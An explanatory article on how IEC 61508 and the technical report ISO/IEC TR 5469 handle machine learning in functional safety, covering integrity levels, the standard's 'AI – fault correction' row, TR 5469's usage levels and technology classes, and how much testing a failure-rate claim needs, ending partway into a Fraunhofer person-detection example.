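# How ISO/IEC TR 5469 and IEC 61508 treat AI in functional safety

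## Functional safety, integrity levels and the 2010 entry on AI

Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on protective systems working correctly, and the term also refers to the engineering discipline that deals with such systems. For example, a pressure sensor, a controller and a fuel shut-off valve make a boiler safer only if all three work, whereas thick walls make it safer regardless. The basic international standard for functional safety is IEC 61508, a seven-part series from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The first edition dates from 1998, the second from 2010, and a third went to its final vote in 2026.

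IEC wrote the IEC 61508 series for engineers who first specify what a system must do and then build it to match. In machine learning, a developer instead collects examples, and a training procedure extracts the behaviour from them. *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a 73-page technical report that IEC issued jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers what this difference means for protective systems. Practitioners know the report by its number, TR 5469.

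### A press and its protective stop

A worker feeds blanks into a metal-forming press through an opening crossed by a light curtain, a row of infrared beams. If a hand breaks a beam while the ram is coming down, a safety controller cuts the drive and the ram stops before the hand reaches it. Engineers call this a protective stop. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) gives the protective stop and the emergency stop as examples of safety functions.

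IEC 61508 calls the press the equipment under control, meaning the machine, plant or vehicle whose hazards the protective system guards against. The ordinary controller that runs the press cycle is separate. The stop is a safety function. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an identical national edition of TR 5469, repeats the IEC definition of a safety function as one "intended to achieve or maintain a safe state" with respect to one specific hazardous event. Here the event is a hand under a moving ram, and the safe state is a ram at rest. A second hazard on the same press, such as a fragment flying out of the die, would need its own safety function and analysis.

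IEC's order of priority for safety measures is to design the hazard out, then add guards and protective devices, then warn the user. Functional safety belongs to the second step, and TR 5469 covers AI only within that step.

The stop can fail in two ways. The first is a random hardware failure, such as the contacts of a relay welding together after years of switching. Nobody can say when this will happen to a given relay, but the rate across thousands of relays is steady enough to measure. The second is a systematic failure, which has a fixed cause that only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation can remove. For example, a programmer might write the controller code so that it ignores the curtain for a moment after each restart. Every press with that code has the flaw from its first day, and fitting a new controller with the same code doesn't remove it.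 Engineers worried mostly about random failures when safety functions consisted of hardware alone, but turned their attention to systematic failures once software was introduced.

### The four integrity levels

How dependable the stop must be is a matter of risk, which depends on how bad the injury would be and how often a hand comes near the ram. IEC 61508 leaves the analyst to work out the requirement for each machine. The analyst expresses it as a safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4, each an order of magnitude stricter than the one below, as Intertek's *Functional Safety Certification Program and Mark Guidance* explains.

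The levels have two numerical scales because some safety functions have to act much more often than others. For a function that has to act no more than once a year (low demand), the measure is the probability that it fails when needed. A gas detector is an example, since years may pass without a leak. For functions that act more often (high demand) or continuously, the measure is dangerous failures per hour. A light curtain on a press is a high-demand example, since a worker may break its beams several times a shift.

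| Level | Low demand: average probability of dangerous failure on demand | High demand or continuous: average dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

Lundteigen, in a course text for the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives the example of a SIL 2 gas detection function with less than one demand a year. Its probability of failing on demand must stay below one in a hundred, so on average it would miss less than one leak a century. A press stop at SIL 3 must fail dangerously less than once in ten million hours, or about 1,100 years of continuous running.

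The second edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) makes the lowest values on each scale the limit of what anyone may claim for a single safety-related system. These are a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ on demand and a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. IEC's reason is that these limits represent what engineers can currently achieve for relatively complex systems.

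### Techniques in place of a failure rate

For hardware, an engineer can add up the failure rates of the parts and compare the sum with the table. IEC 61508 also requires a minimum level of redundancy, which Lundteigen explains as a safeguard against optimistic failure data. Software has no part failure rates to add up, because it does not wear out. It fails when an input triggers a fault already in the code.

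IEC settled this by convention. The introduction to the second edition states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", but it allows developers to treat the numerical target as achieved if the project has met all the requirements of the standard. A SIL 3 claim for software is therefore a claim about how people developed it. Nobody has measured a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. The claim relies on industrial experience that software developed this way fails rarely enough.

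For software, the requirements include a set of tables in Annex A of Part 3. Each row is a technique, each column a SIL, and each cell holds one of four grades:

- HR, highly recommended: a developer who leaves the technique out has to explain why.
- R, recommended, with less force.
- A dash: no recommendation for or against.
- NR, not recommended: a developer who uses the technique has to justify it.

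IEC 61508 demands more at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). In Lundteigen's adaptation of the table on programming languages, a suitable language is highly recommended at all four levels. Checks on the error-prone parts of that language have no grade at SIL 1 and SIL 2 but are highly recommended at SIL 3 and SIL 4.

Through this work, the makers of an element, such as the software in the press's safety controller, achieve a systematic capability from SC 1 to SC 4. This is a grade of confidence that the element is free enough of systematic faults for the matching SIL. The risk analysis sets the SIL required of the whole protective stop, from beam to brake, so an SC 3 controller does not by itself make a SIL 3 stop.

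### Where learned software fits badly

The tables rely on a chain of documents. In one of Lundteigen's examples, the software specification requires the software to trip the reactor on high pressure. The architecture document assigns that logic to a particular controller, and the detailed design identifies the pressure transmitter by name and its card and channel by number. An assessor can trace the requirement through these documents in either direction.

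The chain breaks if a camera and a neural network trained to detect hands replace the light curtain. The specification requires the system to "detect every hand", but nobody has written down what a hand looks like in a torn glove or half behind a sheet of metal. The training images stand in for that description, and training produces numerical weights, none of which corresponds to a requirement. TR 5469 describes a similar problem on the road, where the safety goal is to detect all pedestrians, but it is difficult to define every case that counts as one, such as a person in a wheelchair.

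Annex C of Part 3 lists properties of good safety software, and Lundteigen finds four that AI makes hard to achieve. The specification is implicit in the data, so nobody can show that it is correct. Nobody can review the learned function for design faults as they would review code. The function is neither simple nor easy to understand. Its behaviour may surprise people if the training data were incomplete or performance degrades over time.

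IEC 61508 also includes measures of how much of a program's code the tests have executed, up to every statement and every branch. TR 5469 says that developers can apply these measures to the code that describes a model, but that they mean less there than in traditional code. A typical image network, for example, performs the same multiplications on every picture, so a test with one picture can execute nearly all the code and show almost nothing about how the network will handle the next. It is much harder to cover the range of possible pictures.

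This trouble is mostly confined to the model. The libraries and compiled code that run a network are ordinary software, and TR 5469 treats the usual coding standards as applicable to them. Some detection tasks can also be specified. TR 5469 gives the example of IEC 61496, the standard for light curtains and similar devices, under which person detection breaks down into traceable software functions. For instance, a given number of pixels or measurement samples must return a value within a set tolerance. This presumably works when something measurable, such as an object of a certain size in a certain place, can stand in for a person, but it helps much less when the software has to tell a person from everything else.

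Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, distinguishes AI that learns from other AI. Older symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules, can mostly be verified by standard methods. A trained network is more often a black box, which the techniques of IEC 61508 do not handle. Statistical testing could in theory fill the gap, but Ladkin calls its use for safety-related software controversial.

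### Row 5 of Table A.2

The second edition's one grade for AI stands in Part 3, in Table A.2 on software architecture. Row 5 has the title "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a chip maker's blog post from early 2018, reports its content: not recommended at any level above SIL 1, and at SIL 1 no recommendation either way. The same four grades already appear in IEC (1997), a December 1997 draft of the first edition. The entry is therefore much older than the deep learning to which people now apply it. The draft also shows the company it keeps:

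| Technique, 1997 draft | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault detection and diagnosis | – | R | HR | HR |
| Re-try fault recovery | R | R | R | HR |
| Graceful degradation | R | R | HR | HR |
| Artificial intelligence – fault correction | – | NR | NR | NR |
| Dynamic reconfiguration | – | NR | NR | NR |

Under the draft's wording, a team that uses a technique graded "not recommended" should explain its rationale during safety planning and agree it with the assessor. Lundteigen similarly describes the current grade as strong advice against a technique, which a team has to justify using. A team that omits a highly recommended technique has a corresponding duty to justify the omission.

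The row advises against AI only for fault correction, and only from SIL 2 upwards, where a justified exception remains possible. It lists fault correction among other methods for keeping a system going after something has gone wrong. A program that notices a failing sensor and works out a repair would fall under it, whereas a network that watches for hands carries out the safety function itself. Many readers nevertheless take the row for a general ban. Lundteigen writes that the 2010 edition "does not permit" AI, and Analog Devices applies the row to AI of every kind, but the text supports neither reading. Part 7 of the second edition, which describes the techniques, is even favourable to AI in a supporting role. Analog Devices quotes a sentence from it saying that such systems can support supervisory actions "in a very efficient way".

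TR 5469 provides some further evidence that row 5 does not exclude AI from the start. Its Annex A goes through the technique tables of Part 3 row by row and marks dozens of other rows as applicable to AI, which would be pointless if AI were already excluded. For row 5 itself, it notes only that the requirement is under review. The report does state that some international standards explicitly forbid AI, but it names none.

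The railway software standard has a comparable but broader row, which covers artificial intelligence and machine learning without mentioning fault correction. *Railway Applications*, a plan to amend that standard, would add a reminder that the table is for the architecture of safety-related functions, not strictly the tools developers use.

People still read IEC 61508 as banning AI because its effect is close to a ban. Lundteigen's own reasons come from the Annex C properties, not from row 5. A team with a learned hand detector at SIL 3 would have to justify omitting one highly recommended technique after another. Row 6, dynamic reconfiguration, may be a greater obstacle than row 5, because TR 5469 counts a robot that adjusts its own weights in service as a case of it. KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, by André Steimers and Thomas Bömer of the German accident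 insurers' research institute, comes closest to an accurate description when it states that IEC 61508 has "no usable information" on the subject. The second edition offers no route for learned software, though it does not forbid it, so each team has to argue its case with its own assessor.

### What TR 5469 is, and what force it has

Steimers and Bömer presented TR 5469 as a way to close that gap. Working group 3 of SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, wrote it in liaison with an AI task force of the team that maintains IEC 61508-3. KAN expected publication in mid-2022, and Egawa and Mariani expected it in the summer of 2023. But the vote on the final draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), ran from October to December 2023, and the report was published on 8 January 2024.

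ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers three uses of AI. AI may be part of the safety function, as when a network decides whether a hand is in the way of the press. AI may run the machine while a conventional safety function guards it, as when a learned controller moves the press's ram and an ordinary light curtain stops it. Engineers may also use AI to design the safety function, for example to draft its code. The report divides these uses further by usage level and technology class.

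As a technical report, TR 5469 contains no requirements, so developers cannot claim to comply with it and assessors cannot fail a product for departing from it. Ladkin cautions that courts and other outsiders tend to take any IEC document as a sign of how the profession thinks things should be done, and that they care less than committee members about which parts are binding. In an assessment, TR 5469 is most naturally used to support an argument, such as the written rationale that a "not recommended" grade calls for. Lundteigen calls it a technical specification, but that is a different type of document, which can set requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, is meant to set them.

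## How to classify an AI component under TR 5469

A team that wants to justify an AI component can start with Clause 6 of TR 5469, which classifies components on two scales. The usage level, from A1 to D, indicates how directly the component affects a safety function. The AI technology class, from I to III, indicates how far known methods can establish the safety properties the component needs. A table gives the kind of requirements that would apply to each combination of level and class.

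### Splitting the component into elements

The hand detector on the press, a camera with a neural network, is a stack of software and hardware, and only part of it is learned. TR 5469 lists the typical layers:

- the graph that connects the parts of the application
- the trained model
- the framework in which developers built it, such as PyTorch or TensorFlow
- the compilers that turn it into machine code
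- the libraries of mathematical routines
- the executable code
- the processor

The elements of an AI component can fall in different classes. C++ libraries can go through the ordinary IEC 61508-3 review, so they belong to Class I, while a deep learning model more likely belongs to Class II or III. The safety argument includes all the elements, even those that developers use only to create the model.

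Annex A applies this split to the technique tables of IEC 61508-3, separating elements that depend on the application from those that don't. For example, a hand detector and a fruit-sorting machine can use the same library, but each needs a model trained for its own task.

| Technique | Libraries and running code | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Coding standards | Apply as usual | Very difficult to apply |
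| Certified tools | A certified converter can prepare the model for the target machine | Difficult, because developers usually train models with off-the-shelf frameworks |
| Limits on module size and complexity | Apply as usual | Apply to the number of nodes, connections or layers, not to lines of code |
| Formal proof | Possible for portions of the code | Hardly possible for the whole application |

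Most of the other rows in Annex A have the same remark, that the technique is also applicable to AI, but a note limits the annex to Class I elements. Black-box testing, for example, is "applicable" because a team can do it on a network, but it may not be enough. The only technique the annex rejects outright is stateless design, in which a program keeps no memory from one calculation to the next. The annex gives no reason, and a network that processes each picture separately seems to meet that definition.

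Ladkin objects to how TR 5469 divides an AI system. The wording he quotes separates a model, which holds the knowledge, from an algorithm, which queries the model and resembles an ordinary software library. His counterexample is adaptive flight control, as in NASA's modified F-15 of the early 2000s. A neural network altered the commands to the aircraft's controls so that the pilot could fly normally even after losing some control surfaces. The learned part is the controller, and a wrong command from it can cause harm directly, so nobody should treat it like a library. The published edition of TR 5469 instead separates a model from its parameters. This weakens the objection, because a network's knowledge is in its parameters and TR 5469 does not claim that existing standards cover complex learned parameters.

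### Assigning the usage level

The usage level depends on where the AI sits and whether it can decide anything by itself. In TR 5469 the levels are as follows, here with examples from the press:

- **A1:** The AI is in the safety-related system and can make the system's decisions automatically. The hand detector that stops the ram is A1.
- **A2:** The AI is in the safety-related system but cannot make those decisions. An example is a network that monitors how long the ram takes to stop and reports a worn brake.
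- **B1:** Developers use the AI only while they develop the safety-related system, and automated decision-making is possible. An example is a tool that writes code for the safety controller.
- **B2:** Developers use the AI only during development, and automated decision-making is not possible. An example is a tool that suggests test cases for an engineer to accept or reject.
- **C:** The AI is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly. An example is a learned controller that runs the press cycle so badly that workers keep reaching in to straighten blanks, and the light curtain has to act more often.
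- **D:** The AI is not part of the safety function, and segregation and control of its behaviour keep it from having any effect. An example is a network on a separate computer that counts finished parts.

A component at Level A2 is not always less critical to safety. TR 5469 notes that the evaluation can change with the role of the diagnosis, which may be critical to safety or one minor contribution among many. If only the network would reveal a worn brake, its failure could matter as much as a failure of the hand detector.

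The wording of B1 is ambiguous. It refers to automated decision-making by "the function developed using AI technology", which could mean that the AI tool determines how the function behaves or that the finished function acts automatically. A protective stop always acts automatically, so under the second reading nearly every AI tool used to develop one would be B1. The first reading is more useful because it separates tools that determine how the product behaves from tools that only provide advice.

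*Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb et al., 2026) describes a coding assistant that can test this distinction. Amazon Web Services and the automotive supplier AUMOVIO developed it for C and C++ code in vehicles. It has separate tools for generating a function from its specification, editing existing code, and checking code against rules. One sample task requires engine speed to stay between 800 and 6,000 revolutions per minute, for a function marked ASIL D, the strictest automotive integrity level.

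Zinovyeva and colleagues do not use the TR 5469 levels. The generator appears to be B1, because its code could end up in a vehicle, and the checker appears to be B2, because it changes nothing. But they also want qualified engineers to review everything the assistant produces. An assessor could argue that the engineers therefore make the decisions and that the generator is B2 as well, though the strength of that argument depends on the quality of the review.

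Their results give some reason for caution about automated help with that review. On an automatic count of coding-rule violations in C, the best configuration had 1.22 per function, compared with 2.45 for production code written by AUMOVIO's engineers. The difference arose largely because the program counts fewer violations when precautions are visible, such as a pointer check inside every function, even where an engineer knows that another part of the program already guarantees the pointer is valid, so code can score better without being safer. Nine developers also tried the assistant on their own projects for two weeks. When asked which tool they used most, they chose the checker slightly more often than the others, and they ran it on handwritten code too. But Zinovyeva and colleagues did not measure whether the generated code compiled or passed tests, so the pilot is evidence about working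 habits more than safety. They also warn that a generator and a checker from the same family of models can miss the same defect. A tool at B2 can therefore deserve as much scrutiny as one at B1.

### Assigning the technology class

A component's technology class in TR 5469 depends on what engineers know how to show about it. A component is Class I if a team can develop and review it using existing functional safety standards. It is Class II if those standards are not enough, but the team can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. It is Class III if the team cannot develop and review it using existing standards and no known methods can supply the missing properties.

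A component that learned from data can still be in Class I. If engineers set a model's parameters by hand, as they often can for a simple linear function, assessors can review their reasoning in the usual way. TR 5469 allows the same treatment if a machine-learning procedure found the parameters but engineers then analysed and verified them. Suppose a program learns from records that the press's stopping distance grows with brake temperature at a certain rate. An engineer can check that rate against physics and measurements. Nobody can do this with the millions of weights in an image network, so the hand detector has to be in Class II or III.

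### Combining the two grades

With the repeated entries merged, the classification table in TR 5469 comes down to this:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C; the AI may learn only during development | Apply existing functional safety standards | Apply existing standards as far as they go, and add suitable requirements for the rest | No sufficient set of properties and methods known as of publication in January 2024 |
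| D; the AI may also learn during operation | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards |

The original table has separate rows for A1, A2, B1, B2 and C, but their entries are identical, so the usage level changes the result only between C and D. A Class II hand detector at A1 and a Class II brake monitor at A2 both need an "appropriate set of requirements", and the table does not make the set for A1 stricter. A footnote leaves the team to derive the set from existing standards and the literature that TR 5469 reviews. TR 5469 states that the effectiveness of the additional methods varies with the usage level, but it does not specify how.

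At level D, even a Class III network is acceptable because the safety function does not depend on it. At every other level, the table excludes a network that continues to adjust its weights in service. NASA's adaptive flight controller would therefore have no place in the table if it counted as part of a safety-related system. TR 5469 is a little less strict in a passage on automation, where it calls only for very careful consideration before anyone uses a self-changing system at levels A to C.

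Under the table, an assessor could hardly put a large language model used as a coding assistant in Class I, and if it is in Class III, no known method is sufficient for using it to write safety software. But the model's output is ordinary C code, which engineers can review and test like any other, so a team would probably do better to base its safety case on the reviewed code than on the class of the tool that wrote it. TR 5469 mentions a similar approach for trained models, in which a person extracts some knowledge from the model and re-implements it as traditional software.

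### The pedestrian detector

Annex B of TR 5469 applies the classification to a car. A mission layer perceives the surroundings, plans the route, steers and brakes, while a protection layer identifies when the car has to brake or make a protective stop. Cameras supply images to a deep neural network. The example covers only this network, its cameras and the related monitors. It excludes the radar, the lidar (a laser scanner), the merging of sensor data, and the planning and actuation.

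They assign usage level A1 in one sentence, because the network is in a safety-related system and automated decisions are possible. The class takes longer. They first name seven properties that the network needs and put most of them as questions:

- **Specifiability:** How can anyone specify what a pedestrian looks like in an image?
- **Interpretability:** How can engineers gain insight into the design?
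- **Generalisation:** Can the network handle inputs that lie between its training examples?
- **Domain shift:** Is the network operating under the conditions on which developers trained it?
- **Robustness:** Can small disturbances, malicious or not, change the output?
- **Diversity:** What would make two networks different enough to back each other up?
- **Confidence:** How should engineers treat the network's own confidence levels?

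The drafters then mark where each property matters in the network's data collection, training and operation. This yields twelve combinations of property and stage. For each one, a team would look for measurable criteria and available methods.

Annex B works through one of the twelve, specifiability during training. The criteria for the data are coverage and distribution, such as having images from different types of road in different weather. For the labels, two people independently mark the lane boundaries in each image, and a third marks a random tenth of the images. The methods listed are manual curation and active learning, in which a program selects the examples most worth labelling. Annex B concludes from this that suitable methods can be identified and that the network is in Class II. A second example, a warehouse robot, receives the same grades.

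The conclusion goes further than the example supports. Eleven of the twelve combinations have no worked answer, and the answer for the twelfth gives no figure for how much coverage is enough. A team can copy the order of the steps from the example, but it has to find its own reasons for Class II.

### Where two assessors can disagree

TR 5469 presents its classification scheme, list of usage levels and table only as examples, so an assessor can use a different scheme without contradicting TR 5469. Two assessors who use the TR 5469 scheme can still reach different results.

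Suppose two assessors receive the same hand detector, with the same data and test results, for a protective stop at SIL 3. One finds a published method for each of the seven properties and assigns Class II. The other notes that the Class II definition ends by requiring the methods to achieve the necessary risk reduction. This assessor finds plenty of methods but no evidence that they bring an image network close to the SIL 3 failure rate, and assigns Class III. Both can cite the definition in support, although Class II means more work and Class III means that no known method is sufficient.

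On the stricter reading, the class depends on the SIL, so the same network could be in Class II for a SIL 1 function and Class III for a SIL 3 function. The table does not mention SILs. In their 2022 article for KAN, Steimers and Bömer criticised a draft because its usage levels take no account of the actual risk from the whole system. IEC 61508 already expresses risk through the SIL, so the usage levels might not need to, but only if the SIL enters the classification somewhere. The phrase about necessary risk reduction is the only place where it might.

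Steimers and Bömer's other criticism is harder to answer. The technology class depends on how well a component fits existing standards, not on the features of the technology. This is an odd basis for a document that exists because those standards do not deal with AI. If a later edition of IEC 61508 explained how to develop and review a trained network, the same network could move from Class II to Class I with no change to its weights. Steimers and Bömer thought the classes would be better based on Clause 8, which describes characteristics such as complexity and the risks they bring. The published edition calls those factors highly relevant to the classification but does not make them criteria.

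Clause 10.2.5 of TR 5469, on statistical evaluation, adds to the uncertainty about classification. A team cannot obtain a hard upper limit on a network's error rate, but it can calculate a confidence interval for the maximum error if the test data are similar enough to what the system will encounter in service. TR 5469 then mentions such statistics as part of the justification for both Class II and Class III technology. It is unclear how a Class III component could be justified at levels A1 to C, where the table recognises no sufficient method. The clause may refer only to level D, or it may mean that good statistics could move a component up to Class II. TR 5469 does not explain, so an assessor who distrusts statistical arguments for safety software can keep the hand detector in Class III.

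### Moving a component to level C or D

A team that cannot settle the class can sometimes change the design. On the press, it could put the light curtain back and let the curtain alone stop the ram. The network would only switch on a warning lamp when a hand comes near. It would then be outside the safety function, but its level would be C because the lamp changes how often workers break the beams. This alone would not remove the question of class, because the table treats C like A1, but a network failure, such as missing a hand, would no longer disable the stop.

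TR 5469 describes some arrangements that can serve this purpose. A conventional back-up can take over when a monitor detects unsafe behaviour, or a conventional supervisor can confine the AI's output to a safe range. If the limits are too tight, the AI merely imitates the limiter and brings no benefit. TR 5469 also covers redundant networks that vote on the output. Egawa and Mariani's slides on the 2022 draft present voting as the option for cases with neither a back-up nor known limits, whereas the published edition allows teams to combine all three. Voting by itself does not lower the usage level, because the networks still carry out the safety function.

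A supervisor is much easier to build for AI that controls than for AI that perceives. A conventional circuit can limit the speed of the ram when a learned controller moves it. But a conventional check on a network that recognises hands would have to recognise hands itself, and a team with such a check would have little need for the network.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) applies the scheme to the refuelling of ships with compressed hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks in a closed space, the AI system estimates the leakage rate from the first ten seconds of sensor readings and then forecasts how the gas will spread. Operators see a map of expected concentrations with confidence bounds. An independent emergency shutdown, run by conventional logic, closes the valves when the gas reaches the lower flammability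 limit. Flehmig and colleagues classify the AI system as level D because the shutdown is independent of it.

Level C seems a better fit. The forecast is meant to let operators act early and avoid a costly, disruptive shutdown. A good forecast therefore reduces how often the shutdown is needed, and the drafters of TR 5469 give a changed demand rate as their example of level C. They also assign to C any AI that clearly provides additional risk reduction and whose failure is not critical. One argument for D is that a wrong forecast cannot stop the shutdown from working. But it can mislead the operators, and large errors are quite possible. The average error in the predicted concentration was about 1.8 percentage points, while hydrogen becomes flammable at 4% in air. The data came from 32 experiments and simulations of a 5.8-metre channel, not from a ship.

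One advantage of level D, according to Flehmig and colleagues, is that the models may continue to learn during operation. At level C, the models could learn only during development. The team would also have to assign a technology class to each model and work out the additional requirements for any model in Class II.

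## How to assemble evidence for a machine-learned safety function

A team that keeps a neural network inside a safety function has to show that the function will work. Annex B.3 of TR 5469 gives the example of a robot that carries materials around a warehouse. A network uses camera images to estimate the distance to each visible point. Conventional software turns the resulting depth image into a three-dimensional view and stops the motor if it detects a safety violation, such as a person too close to the robot.

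The robot's other safety functions, such as its emergency stop and speed limit, use no machine learning. The drafters assume that the safety functions are independent of one another and that the navigation software is isolated from them. Only the network and its depth image therefore need a new kind of evidence.

### From a desired property to an acceptance criterion

TR 5469 sorts the evidence by three stages, which it calls the three-stage realization principle. In data acquisition, the team collects images and the corresponding true distances. In knowledge induction, it combines the data with human knowledge to produce a model, which for the robot mostly means training the network. In processing and generation of outputs, the network runs on the robot and estimates depth from new images. The stages make the team examine the data as well as the software. They are not a project schedule,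 which the ordinary safety life cycle already provides.

Within each stage, the team starts from a property the component should have. It breaks the property down into topics, finds methods that address each topic, and derives acceptance criteria from the methods, with numerical thresholds where possible. The criteria then have to fit into an overall argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, for example because it is as low as reasonably practicable.

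Annex B.3 lists six properties for the robot but analyses only verifiability, and only at the output stage. The table traces one topic from that analysis alongside a second topic, domain shift, which occurs when the warehouse differs from the places where the team collected its training images. The annex raises domain shift only as a question, so the rest of the domain shift column is an illustration.

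| Step | Verifiability | Domain shift |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The team can assess how well the network performs | The network still performs well in a new warehouse |
| Topic | When is verification complete? | Which differences between sites affect the depth estimates? |
| Method | Plan the amount and type of test data, and how often to refresh them | Compare images from the new site with the training images, then repeat the stopping tests there |
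| Acceptance criterion | The tests meet stopping criteria that the team set in advance | The robot stops in time in every site test, and the number of tests supports the failure claim |

The annex lists indicators of the network's performance for single pixels, whole images, sequences of images and the entire data set. The choice of indicator matters because an average can hide a dangerous error. If the network gets the floor and walls right but misses an outstretched arm, the average error per pixel will hardly change. A sequence-level indicator, such as whether the arm appears in the depth image early enough for the robot to stop, reflects the hazard much more directly.

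The annex sets no threshold for any of these indicators. Michael Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, worked on TR 5469. Before it was published, he wrote in a mailing-list post, *AI and the virtuous test Oracle* (Kindermann, 2023), that the report offers no clear metric for expected integrity and was meant to give AI and safety specialists a common language. He had seen six or seven other schemes of criteria, nearly all with different foundations, and none defined when a system is safe enough. The robot's team therefore has to derive its own thresholds from the hazard analysis.

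### Ladkin's objection

Ladkin objects to the split between model and algorithm, and so doubts that TR 5469 fits every learned component. His paper came out in August 2024, seven months after TR 5469, but quotes a draft of it. He compares the draft's model to an oracle that an algorithm consults, for instance to make a prediction, and argues that this suits a theorem prover much better than an aircraft.

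In NASA's adaptive flight control, sensor data feed a model of the aircraft and its surroundings, the learned controller receives information from the model, and its commands move the control surfaces. This changes how the aircraft flies, which changes the sensor data, and the loop repeats. The designers fixed in advance what information the controller gets, so it never queries the model. It outputs commands rather than predictions, a difference Ladkin calls irreconcilable. He concludes that the advice in TR 5469 does not apply to such controllers and that no adequate standard covers their functional safety.

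Nobody appears to have published a reply to Ladkin, but the published edition of TR 5469 partly answers him. It drops the split he criticises, and a note to the three-stage diagram states that the diagram leaves out feedback loops for AI that is "tightly bound into decision loops". Ladkin also concedes that the draft mentions prediction only as an example of an output. So TR 5469 doesn't really exclude adaptive control. But it offers little help with it, because the note mentions feedback loops without explaining how to analyse them, and that part of the objection stands.

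The warehouse robot fits the oracle picture well. Ladkin calls a domain precise if its questions have definite answers in the real world, and vague otherwise. The robot's design has an advantage here because it relies on the distance to a surface, which is precise, so a team can measure the right answer with an instrument. Deciding whether a shape counts as a person would be a vague question. For components of this kind, Ladkin thinks it is enough to know which queries the system will make and to argue that the model is accurate on those. The robot's software has to determine whether anything is within stopping distance, so a large error in the distance to a wall thirty metres away may not matter.

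### Four questions about the test data

Clause 9.3.3 of TR 5469 contains four questions that link the test data to the hazard analysis. For example, the robot's hazard analysis might include a worker who crouches in an aisle to pick up a box.

1. **Does every safety-relevant scenario have data?** The team labels its images with attributes such as "crouching" and "partly behind a rack", and checks that each scenario in the hazard analysis appears in the data.
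2. **Do the test data cover all reasonable variations of the situations that cause each risk?** The worker may wear dark clothes, crouch in poor light or hold a sheet of plastic. Five attributes with four values each give 1,024 combinations, which may be too many to stage. Sixteen well-chosen combinations are enough for every pair of values to occur together at least once, but they can miss a failure that needs three conditions at the same time.
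3. **Are the data for each situation numerous and diverse enough?** The number depends on the failure probability that the team wants to claim. Diversity depends on how the team collected the data, since a thousand images of one volunteer in one aisle add little to the first few.
4. **Are the results stable under changes that a person would regard as unimportant?** The team can add noise, dim the image or tilt the camera slightly, and check that the robot still stops. It also keeps the test images independent of the training images, for example by having a separate team collect them in other warehouses.

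All four answers depend on knowing the correct output for each test. A laser scanner can measure the true distance to most surfaces, though not reliably to glass or clear wrapping film. A simulator provides exact distances, but the team then has to show that its images are realistic enough for the purpose.

The evidence stops being valid when the network changes. In conventional software, engineers usually design the measures against different hazards so that they don't interfere, and can test them separately. But retraining a person-detection network on more examples of crouching workers may make it worse at detecting people who step out from behind a rack. The team therefore has to repeat the tests for every hazard, not only the one it tried to fix.

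### How much testing a failure claim needs

TR 5469 recommends deriving the size of a test from the target failure rate and a confidence level, and gives 95% as an example. It does not include the calculation or set a SIL for the robot, so the figures here are only illustrative.

Suppose the stop fails with probability *p* each time the robot needs it. The chance of no failures in *n* independent demands is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the true probability is below *p*, the team needs enough failure-free demands to bring that chance down to 5%, which is *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 3/*p*. The same reasoning works for a failure rate per hour.

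| Claim, at 95% confidence | Test needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| Below 0.01 per demand | 299 demands |
| Below 0.001 per demand | 2,995 demands |
| Below one in a million per hour | About 3 million hours |
| Below one in ten million per hour | About 30 million hours |

A team could stage 299 demands in a few days. Demonstrating a rate of one dangerous failure per million hours, the upper limit of SIL 2 for a function that acts often, would take 1,000 robots running continuously for about 125 days. Demonstrating the upper limit of SIL 3 would take the same fleet almost three and a half years. If one dangerous failure occurs during the SIL 2 test, the required operating time rises from about 3 million hours to about 4.7 million.

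Even these figures rely on favourable assumptions:

- The demands are independent. Thirty pictures of the same worker in the same second are closer to one demand than to thirty.
- The model does not change. After retraining, the count starts again unless the team can justify carrying over the earlier hours.
- Test conditions match use. Hours in an empty warehouse at night say almost nothing about a busy day shift.
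- Somebody notices every failure. If the network misses a worker who steps aside in time, there is no accident to report, so the team needs another sensor or a reviewer to record the miss.

TR 5469 also suggests including more examples of rare but serious events than would occur in service. This is sensible for finding faults, but the share of failures in the test no longer estimates the failure rate in service. The team has to weight the results by how often each event occurs in service, or make a separate claim for each kind of event.

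An argument from failure-free hours in the field resembles the "proven in use" argument that IEC 61508 already has for existing products. The third edition of Part 7 revises the annex on that argument with new wording, explanations and examples, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3*. While a fleet collects these hours among workers, it would need a conventional sensor to provide the stop.

### A person detector for a robot arm

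In a project at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, a team tried to reach a failure target with fewer data. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, by Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, describes a robot arm that has to stop when a person approaches but keep working when an automated vehicle passes. Three ceiling cameras monitor the arm. The team followed a development cycle from ISO/PAS 8800, a document on AI in road vehicles, and listed TR 5469 among the relevant documents. Its target, taken from the machinery standard ISO 13849-1, was fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, which is also the upper limit of SIL 1.

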